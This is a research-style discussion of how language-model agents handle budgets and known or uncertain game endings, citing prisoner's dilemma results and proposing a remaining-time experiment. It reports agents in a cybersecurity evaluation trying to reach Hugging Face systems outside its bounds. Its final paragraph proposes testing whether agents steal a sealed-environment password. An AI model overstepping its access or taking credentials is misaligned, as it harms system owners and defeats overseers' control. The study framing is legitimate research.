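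An agent that has to spread a budget over many tasks needs to know more than the size of the budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses prompts in which a model has $10,000 for web searches across 500 questions. One version gives the number of searches the model can still afford. Another gives the price of a search and the number already made, so the model has to work out how many it can still afford. At $50 a search, a model that has made 120 searches can afford 80 more. That is plenty if 50 questions remain but few if 400 do, just as the value of an hour to the agent with a fixed stock depended on W/T. If a model overspends only in the second version, it is probably getting the arithmetic wrong.

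None of these experiments told an agent how many minutes or hours it had left, so they provide no sound evidence about how agents respond to limits on clock time. An agent can spend an hour on one slow tool call or make a hundred calls in a minute.

### Games with a known last round

The prisoner's dilemma gives clearer predictions about a known end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier examples. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the full history. Models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games.

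| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro was still cooperating more than half the time in round 9, so its sudden drop in cooperation in round 10 is good evidence that it took the known end into account. Its behaviour is close to the best response to a partner who follows grim trigger. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, in line with strict backward induction, but it might have done the same in a game with no known end.

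The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction to these choices. Its decline in cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% could also be partly a response to opponents who defected first. Running the same game with an uncertain end would help separate these explanations.

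*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports games that always lasted 15 rounds, though the models didn't know this. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The paper's first version mistakenly applied the theory for a known end to these results, and a later version corrected this. The lack of a final drop fits the theory for an unknown end. However, the players could also message each other, so comparing these games with Affonso's doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the last round.

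Models can also miscalculate how long a game is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model explained its move in a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round, but gave the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. The model argued for cooperation, which is the better choice in a game with an expected length of four rounds if the partner follows grim trigger. In the actual game, with the same partner, cooperating is worth 4 units and defecting 5.33.

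Results for one model may not hold for its successor. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### An experiment that would isolate remaining time

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a bounded cybersecurity evaluation tried to access systems far outside it that belonged to the AI company Hugging Face, according to an independent investigation by METR that August. The incident doesn't isolate the effect of lifetime, because there is no comparison with the same agents under a longer or shorter time limit.

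A clean test would vary only the stated remaining time and keep the model, goal and resources the same. The coin-game test did this, but it used only one kind of choice and its rule about debts was unclear. A better test could offer the agent the ten-step investment that raises output from 1 unit per step to 1.25. One set of instructions would count only output before the last step. A second set would also award 5 units for leaving the improvement behind. As a control, the agent would also guess digits in a sequence that its guesses can't affect.

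| Stated steps left | Invest if nothing counts afterwards? | Invest if the improvement left behind is worth 5? | Best digit guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no | no | the more probable digit |
| 40 | no | yes | the more probable digit |
| 60 | yes | yes | the more probable digit |
| 1,000 | yes | yes | the more probable digit |

An agent that responds correctly to remaining time would switch its choice with between 40 and 60 steps left in the first version, and between 20 and 40 in the second. If it also guessed digits less accurately when it had little time, the short limit would be affecting its performance in general.

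The researchers could avoid deceiving the agents by giving each one the number of steps it was promised and comparing only the first choices. The prompts should be the same length and contain no advice about saving or hurrying. After the first choice, the researchers should ask the agent how many steps it thinks it has left. They should also repeat the test with an uncertain ending but the same expected number of steps. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a similar contrast between fixed and random endings in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers would need about 390 runs for each stated length to detect a change from 50% to 60% in how often agents invest.

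Researchers could then replace the investment with something the agent has no permission to take, such as a colleague's password in a sealed test environment. Taking the password would produce a net gain only after five steps. If agents took it more often with 1,000 steps left than with three, they would be treating it as an investment. If they took it equally often in both cases, a short lifetime would provide no protection against such theft.
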